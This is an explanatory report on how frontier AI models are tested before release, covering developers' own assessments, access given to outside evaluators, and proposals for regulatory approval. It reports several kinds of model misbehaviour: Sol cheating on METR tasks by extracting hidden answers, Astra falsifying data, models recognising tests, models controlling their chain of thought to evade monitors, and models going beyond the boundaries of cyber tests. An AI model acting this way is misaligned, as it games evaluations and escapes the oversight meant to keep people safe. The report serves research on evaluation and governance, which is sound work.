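# Early access for accredited auditors and shared international testing of frontier AI models

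## Why developers test their own models, and what would replace that

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. These companies also do most of the testing used to decide whether a new model is safe to release. An alternative would move much of that testing outside these companies. Independent auditors formally recognized by some authority would examine a model while its developer was still training it, and public institutions in several countries would run the same agreed tests on it. Only parts of such a system exist.

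### From training to release

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a very large neural network to predict text, slightly adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) after each batch of data. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example answers, human feedback and practice tasks to shape its behaviour and improve its skills. Developers increasingly use this stage to make models more capable, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific review. A model can therefore acquire a dangerous skill late in development.

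During training, the developer saves copies of the parameters. Each copy is a checkpoint, and one saved before the release version is finished is an intermediate checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, calls them "snapshots". It also describes a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Testers need such a version because an ordinary one may refuse the task they want to measure.

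Developers train some safeguards into a model, so that it refuses certain requests, and place others around it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automatic filters sent risky questions about cyberattacks or biology to an older, weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Developers combine these layers with monitoring after release so that one failure does not remove all protection, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. They can also remove one layer and keep the others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, and that everyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial cyber or biomedical work must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

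So release already happens in steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, likewise described a plan to give a group of testers the model's most advanced cyber functions first. But in both cases the company chose who got access first, and they got a nearly finished product.

### What a company's own assessment contains

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside evaluators also tested some versions, and the company considered their findings in its launch decision.

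Part of such a self-assessment measures what the model can do with few restrictions. For biology, Anthropic had experts work through weapons scenarios, generally with a helpful-only version, and rate the help they received from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (insight that few experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. The company had marked scores above 0.80 as notable. For cyberattacks, Anthropic used four sets of tests, and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them.

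Another part measures whether the safeguards work. Testers try to get around the model's refusals and filters (a successful attempt is a jailbreak), and they count how often the filters block harmless requests. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. Anthropic let the filters block more harmless requests than with Opus 5 in exchange for a wider safety margin.

Both companies then decide how to proceed under safety frameworks that they wrote themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Company leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

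In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through this process in 27 days. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 18 August it said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, having concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold but that added protections, including stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, were good enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety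 overview*, a model at this threshold can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI set the threshold, judged that Astra met it, and decided how to respond.

### The case for self-assessment, and the doubts

Developers have decent reasons to test their own models. They have the model, its training records and their staff to hand. Their internal evaluations were also more mature than independent ones when the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency reviewed the field in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024). Secrecy matters too, for safety as well as commercial reasons. Developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing those details would help people trying to make them.

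Speed may be the most practical reason developers test their own models. Staff can test a checkpoint the day it exists, while an outsider needs a contract, an account and time. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model was released publicly on 17 November, four days after the final report.

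A software trade group told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. That is plausible, even coming from an interested party, but it is a much stronger argument against publication than against letting an auditor read the assessments in confidence.

One reason to doubt a company's tests of its own models is that the company decides whether to delay a release and loses revenue if it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. It also describes how people who work closely together stop voicing doubts, even when no one acts in bad faith. Finally, a test involves many small choices, and in a self-assessment the company makes all of them.

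A developer that tests its own models chooses the test settings, which can affect how the models rank. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated the way it ran a virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning modes. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to mean anything, and it may well be right, but a reader who saw only one set of figures would not know that the order depended on the setup. The company also chooses which tests to keep. It plans to drop one on evading DNA-synthesis screening because it doubts that the scores are a good indication of whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

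Thresholds leave developers still more room for judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a bit, and then Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed a line. He thinks most of these decisions are good, and he agreed with the one on biology, but he wanted to know what number would have changed it. He disagreed outright with the decision on automated AI research. Anthropic had cleared Mythos 5.1 in September partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. By November, Mowshowitz noted, the outside evaluation group METR had estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was running about 1.9 times faster, and potentially up to 3 times. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but when a result is that close to the threshold, it matters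 who interprets it.

Outsiders know about these choices because Anthropic disclosed them. Undisclosed choices are a harder problem, since public documents rarely show whether a company softened or held back a bad result, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Even when outsiders get inside access, developers can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work and what gets published.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, cautions that it remains very hard to build a test that reliably measures what its designer intended. Outside auditors face this difficulty too. Developers see outsiders partly as extra hands. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, lists among their functions adding expertise or capacity in busy periods, which has less to do with checking a company's safety claims.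 NTIA concluded that both internal and outside assessments are important and that the internal one will often be the starting point. Under an outside system, the company would therefore keep testing its models but would no longer be the sole judge of them.

### Evaluation, audit, accreditation, approval

Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI* that people often use these words interchangeably, which leads to mismatched expectations. To see how they differ, suppose the worry is that a model helps people attack computer systems.

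An evaluation is a measurement that anyone with access to the model can make. For example, a tester might put forty programs with known security flaws on isolated machines, give the model some tools and a time limit, and count how many it breaks into. Whether a count of twelve is alarming is a separate question, which is why Bogen recommends that evaluators set the threshold of concern before they run the test. Twelve may also understate what the model can do, since better prompts, better tools or a version that does not refuse might raise the count to thirty. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

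An audit starts from a claim or a standard. For example, a company might claim that its model falls below the danger threshold and that its filters stop nearly all harmful requests. The auditor checks whether the company tested the same version it plans to sell, whether the testers tried hard to draw out the model's capabilities, whether anyone left out bad runs, and whether the person who signed off had the power to refuse. Most of this requires records that the public never sees, so Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of a frontier AI audit. An audit may include a new evaluation, but a good score on the forty programs does not amount to an audit.

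Before accrediting an auditor, an authority examines whether the firm can run a cyber test competently and whether it has financial ties to the company it would audit. The authority can later withdraw the accreditation. Without this step, anyone can claim to be an auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the existing market for checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, and levels of assurance to show readers how much an auditor had taken on trust.

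Approval is the decision to allow a model's release. At OpenAI, the leadership makes that decision. Even if an accredited auditor correctly found that a model far exceeded the risk threshold, the company could still release it unless a law, contract or promise attached a consequence to that finding.

### The proposed arrangement

Under the alternative, accredited auditors would receive intermediate checkpoints before business partners, paying customers and the public. Government institutions from several countries would also run evaluations with the same tasks, settings and scoring, so that their results could be compared.

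Besides saving time, early access lets auditors see how a model changes across snapshots. Anthropic generally bases its final judgement of risk on that trend and on the release candidate. Early access also matters because a model can do damage before it is released, as OpenAI's August incident showed. The drawback is that a finding about an intermediate checkpoint may no longer hold after another month of post-training.

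Only parts of this proposal are in operation, and nobody has yet combined accreditation, early checkpoints and common international tests into one system. Outside groups test some models before release, which can make a difference. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the surrounding filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. With all safeguards on, the model had always refused, so the weakness was in one layer. Ten government bodies also belong to an international network that works on shared testing.

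What any particular arrangement is worth depends on the answers to six questions:

- Who gets access? A company may pick its testers, or an authority may decide who qualifies. People inside a company have the best view and the least independence, and accreditation is an attempt to get both in one place.
- When? Access during training leaves room to change course. Access a week before launch leaves room for small repairs.
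- To what? Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. White-box access opens the weights, the internal activations and the architecture, and grey-box access lies in between. It also matters whether testers get a version without safeguards, and whether they see documents and staff.
- Who pays? An auditor who lives on fees from the company under audit has a reason to be gentle.
- Who learns the result? It may stop with the developer, or go on to a government, to other countries' institutes or to the public. If the developer controls publication, silence tells outsiders nothing.
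- What follows from a bad result? The developer might have to fix the problem, delay the release or stop training. It might also be free to carry on.

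## What outside testers have received before release

Private groups were testing unreleased models before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Four appear repeatedly in the published record: METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage; SecureBio, which tests whether models can help with biological weapons; and Irregular, which tests whether they can help with cyberattacks. Developers invite these groups to test, and the groups schedule their work around the developers' launch dates.

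### Days of access, model by model

Some of the dates come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Evaluators publish others. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the dates up to April 2026. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The later rows of the table come from METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

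| Model and release | Outside tester | Time | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | One checkpoint, black-box |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual experts | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | Successive snapshots |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
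| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Early checkpoints and launch candidates |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo | Less than a week | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Pre-release checkpoint |
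| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not published | Final checkpoint, and one without safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days to final report | Early variant, then an updated one |

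Many other models had outside testers but no published dates, and the testers in the table did different jobs, so the rows don't show a clear trend. Still, nothing in the table suggests that testers now get more time. METR went from seven days with GPT-4.5 to three weeks with GPT-5 within six months, and the published testing periods since then have ranged from three to 18 days. Individual entries are also somewhat uncertain. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

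How much time testers have before release also matters. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model six days later. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

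The access testers receive has changed more than the time they have to use it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that o3's testers got early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, cyber and biology testers tried the model with and without its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some testers could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can show that it is cheating or deliberately doing badly.

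### Two tests from 2026

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" (helpful-only) version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's coding tool Codex and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes 50% of the time.

The measurement failed because the model cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.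 It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied.

METR published its evaluation on 26 June 2026, the same day OpenAI gave Sol to its "trusted partners", according to R&D World. At least in this case, an outside evaluator had the model before business partners did.

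OpenAI brought in more testers for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio tested an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two versions with safeguards, and ran its capability tests with the surrounding filters off. Irregular tested the model's hacking skills. Four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak the model and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

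Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could run large numbers of tests on only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra's chain of thought mentioned that this might be a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

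### What testers may publish

OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, they also need its written approval to publish anything, which the company describes as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version or snapshot that the public cannot yet use. Read literally, this covers findings about an unreleased intermediate checkpoint even after the finished model is on sale, so a tester could publish them only if OpenAI agreed.

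OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says no payment depends on the result.

METR wrote in its report on Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would only look for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone after the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it supported the evaluation as a way to work out how such evaluations should run.

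### Why an intermediate checkpoint can mislead

Suppose again that a tester gives a model forty programs with known security flaws, but this time the model is an intermediate checkpoint. It breaks into twelve of them, and the developer releases the finished model five weeks later. The tester wants to know how many the finished model could break into, and twelve may be a poor estimate.

Test results from an early checkpoint can become outdated because the model keeps learning. Five more weeks of reinforcement learning might raise the count to twenty. OpenAI saw a different ability grow during Astra's reinforcement learning, which was control over what the model wrote in its chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words on request. A model that is good at this could hide its intentions from monitors that read the chain of thought. The finished model succeeded in 61% of attempts of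 roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester with an early Astra checkpoint would therefore probably have trusted the finished model's chain of thought too much. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR allowed for such changes with GPT-5 by also assessing the risk from further development before release.

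Safeguards change too, and the resulting error can go in either direction. A checkpoint with little refusal training looks more dangerous than the product will be, as did the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received, which rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. But refusals also hide ability, because tests normally count a refused task as a failure. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line, but it scored 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. If the checkpoint in the example refused to attack ten of the forty programs, its twelve successes came from thirty attempts, and nobody knows how it would have done on the other ten.

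The tester's setup may also be too weak. A model that works through a long task needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry. OpenAI warns in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) that a poor harness can keep an ability from showing up in the results. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness preserved the important parts of its earlier work. The token budget also affects results. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million on one set of cyber tests, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester who has had a new checkpoint for only a few days is unlikely to have found the best setup for it.

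Astra's cyber tests may show how large this effect can be. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts gave the model up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into the official release of a hardened browser after 41 hours and a hardened operating system within 12. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough. But OpenAI's Critical threshold is about hardened targets, and someone with only Irregular's results might well have put Astra below it.

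Tests can also overstate ability. GPT-5.4's time horizon at first appeared to be roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim checkpoints of Astra inferred that only one did from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true".

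### From the checkpoint to the released model

A tester can correct for much of this with the right material. At the least, the developer has to tell the tester exactly which version it is supplying and what training, tools and safeguards it adds afterwards. Otherwise the tester cannot guess which results are out of date.

A helpful-only version from the same stage of training helps testers tell whether a model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it. The extra training that removes refusals can change other things too, so this version is an imperfect substitute for the ordinary one. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 on one protein test, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary version, but it scored slightly higher on a test about how viruses enter cells. Testers also need the version with safeguards, because the public will use that one. Versions with lowered safeguards need careful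 handling. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside testers.

The developer can help with elicitation by sharing what its own staff know about getting the most out of the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators such guidance and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, so that the result does not rest on a stripped-down setup. It also asks them to state which kind of claim they are testing. A score for one kind can easily mislead a reader who takes it for another. To measure a model's best performance, evaluators should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user might have. To compare two models, they should test both under the same conditions, even if one of them then performs below its best. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack that the expected attacker could mount.

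The most direct way to close the gap is to repeat part of the test on the release candidate. In the example, the tester might rerun the twelve successes and the ten refusals, plus a few programs that the checkpoint nearly broke into. If little has changed, the earlier results probably still hold. If the model now breaks into most of the programs that the checkpoint narrowly failed on, the tester needs to start again, which is possible only if there is enough time before launch.

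When there is no time for a rerun, the developer's internal scores for both versions can fill some of the gap, but evaluators don't always see them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that in one evaluation, METR received only an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than nothing, but METR could not check the claim itself.

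### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues also proposed a common vocabulary for what testers receive. They distinguish what a tester can do with the model, what the tester knows about it and how long the tester has, and combine these into three levels.

Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, though it includes intermediate checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the option to turn off filters. The company also supplies basic facts, such as the standing instructions it gives the model, the topics it left out of the training data and brief statements about its internal tests. This is enough to find obvious weaknesses and some dangerous abilities. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so a tester who finds nothing has learned fairly little. The paper treats this level as suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.

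Access Level 2 adds grey-box access and more information, including a detailed description of the company's test methods. Testers can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a black-box tester may need thousands of samples to notice, while a tester with log-probabilities can estimate that rate from far fewer. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, so it gives a better idea of the most the model could do. The paper suggests this level for large jumps in capability, and suggests that companies could offer it today.

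Access Level 3 gives testers white-box access and comprehensive information. They can inspect and change the model's internal activity, and read the company's full test reports and transcripts. This lets them look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, which are hard to detect from outputs alone. This level also carries the greatest security risk, since a tester might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. The risk is smaller if the parameters stay on the developer's servers. In January 2026, the authors knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this level of access with a closed model.

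The first two access levels come with at least 20 working days and the third with more. Deeper access usually takes longer to use, and a tester with a week would get little from a large set of internal reports. Deeper access can partly make up for less time, though, because log-probabilities let a tester learn more from fewer samples. According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

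By this standard, most of the tests in the table fell short of even the lowest level, at least on time. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before release, but it is unclear whether it kept its access until the end. Some testers get parts of a higher level. The four red-teaming organisations that worked on Astra had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, so they could see which layer of safeguards had blocked a request. This is one item from Access Level 2 and is useful for finding jailbreaks, but OpenAI mentions no fine-tuning or log-probabilities. A company can therefore truthfully report "grey-box access" while offering much less than Charnock and colleagues have in mind.

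A longer review delays release, and developers may change a model a great deal in 20 working days. The longer the review, the more important it is to rerun the tests on the final version.

### What developers want from outside tests

The industry has its own account of what third-party assessment is for. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

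In confirmation, outsiders check the company's own work. They may rerun its tests, ask whether those tests measure the right thing, or check whether the results support the conclusion that a model is safe. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters it planned to publish. Its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, to see what an attacker might achieve. Few outside groups could have afforded to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess it instead. The reviewers recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others.

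Robustness means that outsiders use their own methods, as METR and Apollo do, or attack the safeguards. A conclusion is more likely to be right if two groups reach it by different methods. Supplementation means that outsiders help with a company's own testing, for example when virologists help design its biology tests.

The Forum argues that open-ended tests are most valuable on models that are ready for release or already out, because earlier results may be "development artifacts". This counts against having auditors start with intermediate checkpoints. The argument is reasonable for judging what customers will face, and the checkpoint problems above support it. It is weaker for dangers inside the company, where staff may use a checkpoint months before anyone else sees it. The Forum also considers reviews of test methods most useful early, while the developer can still change the tests.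 Outsiders could review the methods and look for early warnings during training, then measure the release candidate at the end, which would fit both views quite well.

But the Forum leaves the timing and depth of outside work to the developer. It holds that third parties can complement internal processes but not replace them. None of its three functions gives an outsider a say in release decisions.

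### What evaluators complain about

Short notice is the best-documented complaint, and developers partly concede it. Anthropic described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". UK AISI could not complete some of its tests of Astra and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Rate limits, which cap how many queries a tester can send, get less attention, but they matter a great deal for detecting rare behaviour. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of Apollo's runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists cost and rate limits among five reasons why outsiders may fall behind a company's own staff. Its author was fairly relaxed about cost, expecting that donors could cover it if companies charged no markup.

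The same author doubted that safeguards would be much of an obstacle, but several commenters disagreed. One wrote that Apollo had no access to Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research. Another, writing as a METR employee, said that always being subject to those filters would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well the model does such research, but could not say what access METR had. These remarks are informal, but they suggest that evaluators may not feel free to complain publicly about the access they lack.

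Silent changes to a model are harder to document because a tester may not notice them. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it is "continually iterating" on its models and that its scores for older ones come from recent snapshots, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the exact version they tested, even after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the work.

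METR's most serious concern is that a model could learn to avoid detection, which no amount of ordinary pre-release testing can rule out. It found Sol's cheating fairly reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported other misbehaviour of this kind and would presumably notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model appeared much better behaved. Finding out whether that model was actually better behaved or was hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, such as METR (2026) had when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

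## Proposals to make training or release wait for outside review

The outside testers described so far can warn a developer but cannot stop it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that developers' own safety frameworks include commitments to halt deployment or even development. Each company decides when its commitments apply. Four proposals would give that decision to someone else.

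The policy report *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a complete approval process modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sketches how simple reporting duties could grow into an approval requirement. In June 2026, Anthropic published a legislative proposal, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, summarised in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Two months later, Mike Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compared testing by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, with testing by private auditors licensed by the government.

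All four use compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, to help decide which models need testing. A developer can calculate this before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a test | What counts as failure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The developer, while a regulator watches and repeats a sample | Plans to use more than 10^26 operations | Any unmet item on a list written for that model | The regulator's board |
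| Belfield | Government institutes and other independent bodies | 10^26 operations, rising over time | No convincing evidence that the model is acceptably safe and secure | The regulator |
| Amodei | A government agency or authorised private bodies | A compute threshold | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The government |
| Sexton, public route | CAISI | Training volume and capability | Unacceptably high risk of catastrophic harm | CAISI |
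| Sexton, private route | Licensed auditors, paid by developers | Training volume and capability | Imminent catastrophic risk, under a bill in Congress | The Secretary of Commerce |

### Permission to train

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer that plans to cross the threshold must apply to a new regulator before starting training. The application describes the model's design, its data, the training schedule and data-centre security. The developer also predicts how the model will score on tests at several checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each prediction. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials decides whether the predictions are believable and whether the planned security is strong enough for a model with those abilities.

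During training, the developer tests each checkpoint. If a score falls outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its later predictions and, if the new ones are much higher, tighten security. The board can force a pause if it would not have authorised the run on the new predictions. The report's extreme case is a model that matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and should still improve a lot. Developers would have a reason to predict honestly, because predicting too high means paying for unneeded security and predicting too low risks a pause.

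This approach depends on accurate predictions. Developers can forecast fairly well how general performance improves with compute, but specific abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and the report acknowledges that a developer may be unable to explain why. The board would learn of an unexpected ability at the next checkpoint, so how soon it finds out depends on how often the developer tests. One suggestion is to run cheap tests very often and the full set at longer intervals.

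During training, the regulator also writes the list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them. In aviation, such requirements are very exact; for instance, a plane's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard ones. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and *Certified Safe* does not supply one. It suggests that early versions might lean towards general principles, which would leave the board a lot of discretion over what counts as failure.

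When training ends, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator has white-box access to the model and repeats some of the experiments, perhaps without announcing which ones in advance. If the model doesn't meet a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or request approval for a narrower use.

Belfield proposes phasing in a similar requirement. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Independent bodies would test the model both during and after training. If it failed a test before release, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training, so failure would often mean delaying release to make fixes.

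To give companies a reason to comply, Belfield also suggests that governments could let only cooperating companies build up the large stocks of advanced chips that frontier training requires. To find unreported training runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with such a run.

The compute threshold is a weak point in both schemes. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. If developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his scheme. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator call in a smaller model for review if its design or expected abilities were unusual,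 which helps only if the developer describes the model honestly.

### Permission to release

Amodei writes that Anthropic did not ask for binding rules in 2023 and 2024, and supported transparency laws instead, because the risks were still too unclear to write good rules. He thinks the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, now justify binding rules. Under the new proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above the threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei leaves open the difficult question of how large a risk has to be before it is unacceptable.

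Sexton sees giving the job to CAISI as attractive because everyone's role is clear and a government body can use classified information. But he considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year. Private auditors might work faster and keep the decision further from the White House, but they would depend on fees from the companies they audit.

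The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would put the private route into law. An auditor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model, so the developer can release it if no auditor reports such a risk.

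Probably the most important difference between the proposals is whether a model needs approval before release or can be released unless someone blocks it. *Certified Safe* would keep a model internal until the board approves it, while the FRONTIER Act would let it proceed unless the Secretary blocks it. Amodei's proposal is closer to the FRONTIER Act, though it makes the test compulsory. The two kinds of rule lead to different outcomes only when the evidence is unclear, which is often the case. METR, for example, considered none of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. With a result like that, an approval rule would delay the model's release, while a blocking rule would allow it.

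### A hypothetical timetable

Suppose that training takes 120 days and a full audit takes 28. Those 28 days contain 20 working days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for basic access. If the auditors start when training ends, they finish on day 148.

Suppose the auditors start with the checkpoint from day 90. They finish on day 118, two days before training ends. They then spend 7 days checking the final model and finish on day 127, which is 21 days sooner than without staging the audit.

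The drawback is that the last 30 days of training get only the short check. Those days are a quarter of the run, and they may well be when post-training gives the model new skills and most of its safeguards. A week, which is as long as METR had for its entire test of GPT-4.5, is not much time to look for them.

The auditors could start a little later without delaying the release. If they took the checkpoint from day 92, they would finish on day 120, when the final model became available. Each day they wait beyond day 92 delays the release by a day and shortens the lightly checked stretch of training by a day. Starting on day 106, for example, would save only 7 days but leave only 14 days of training to the short check.

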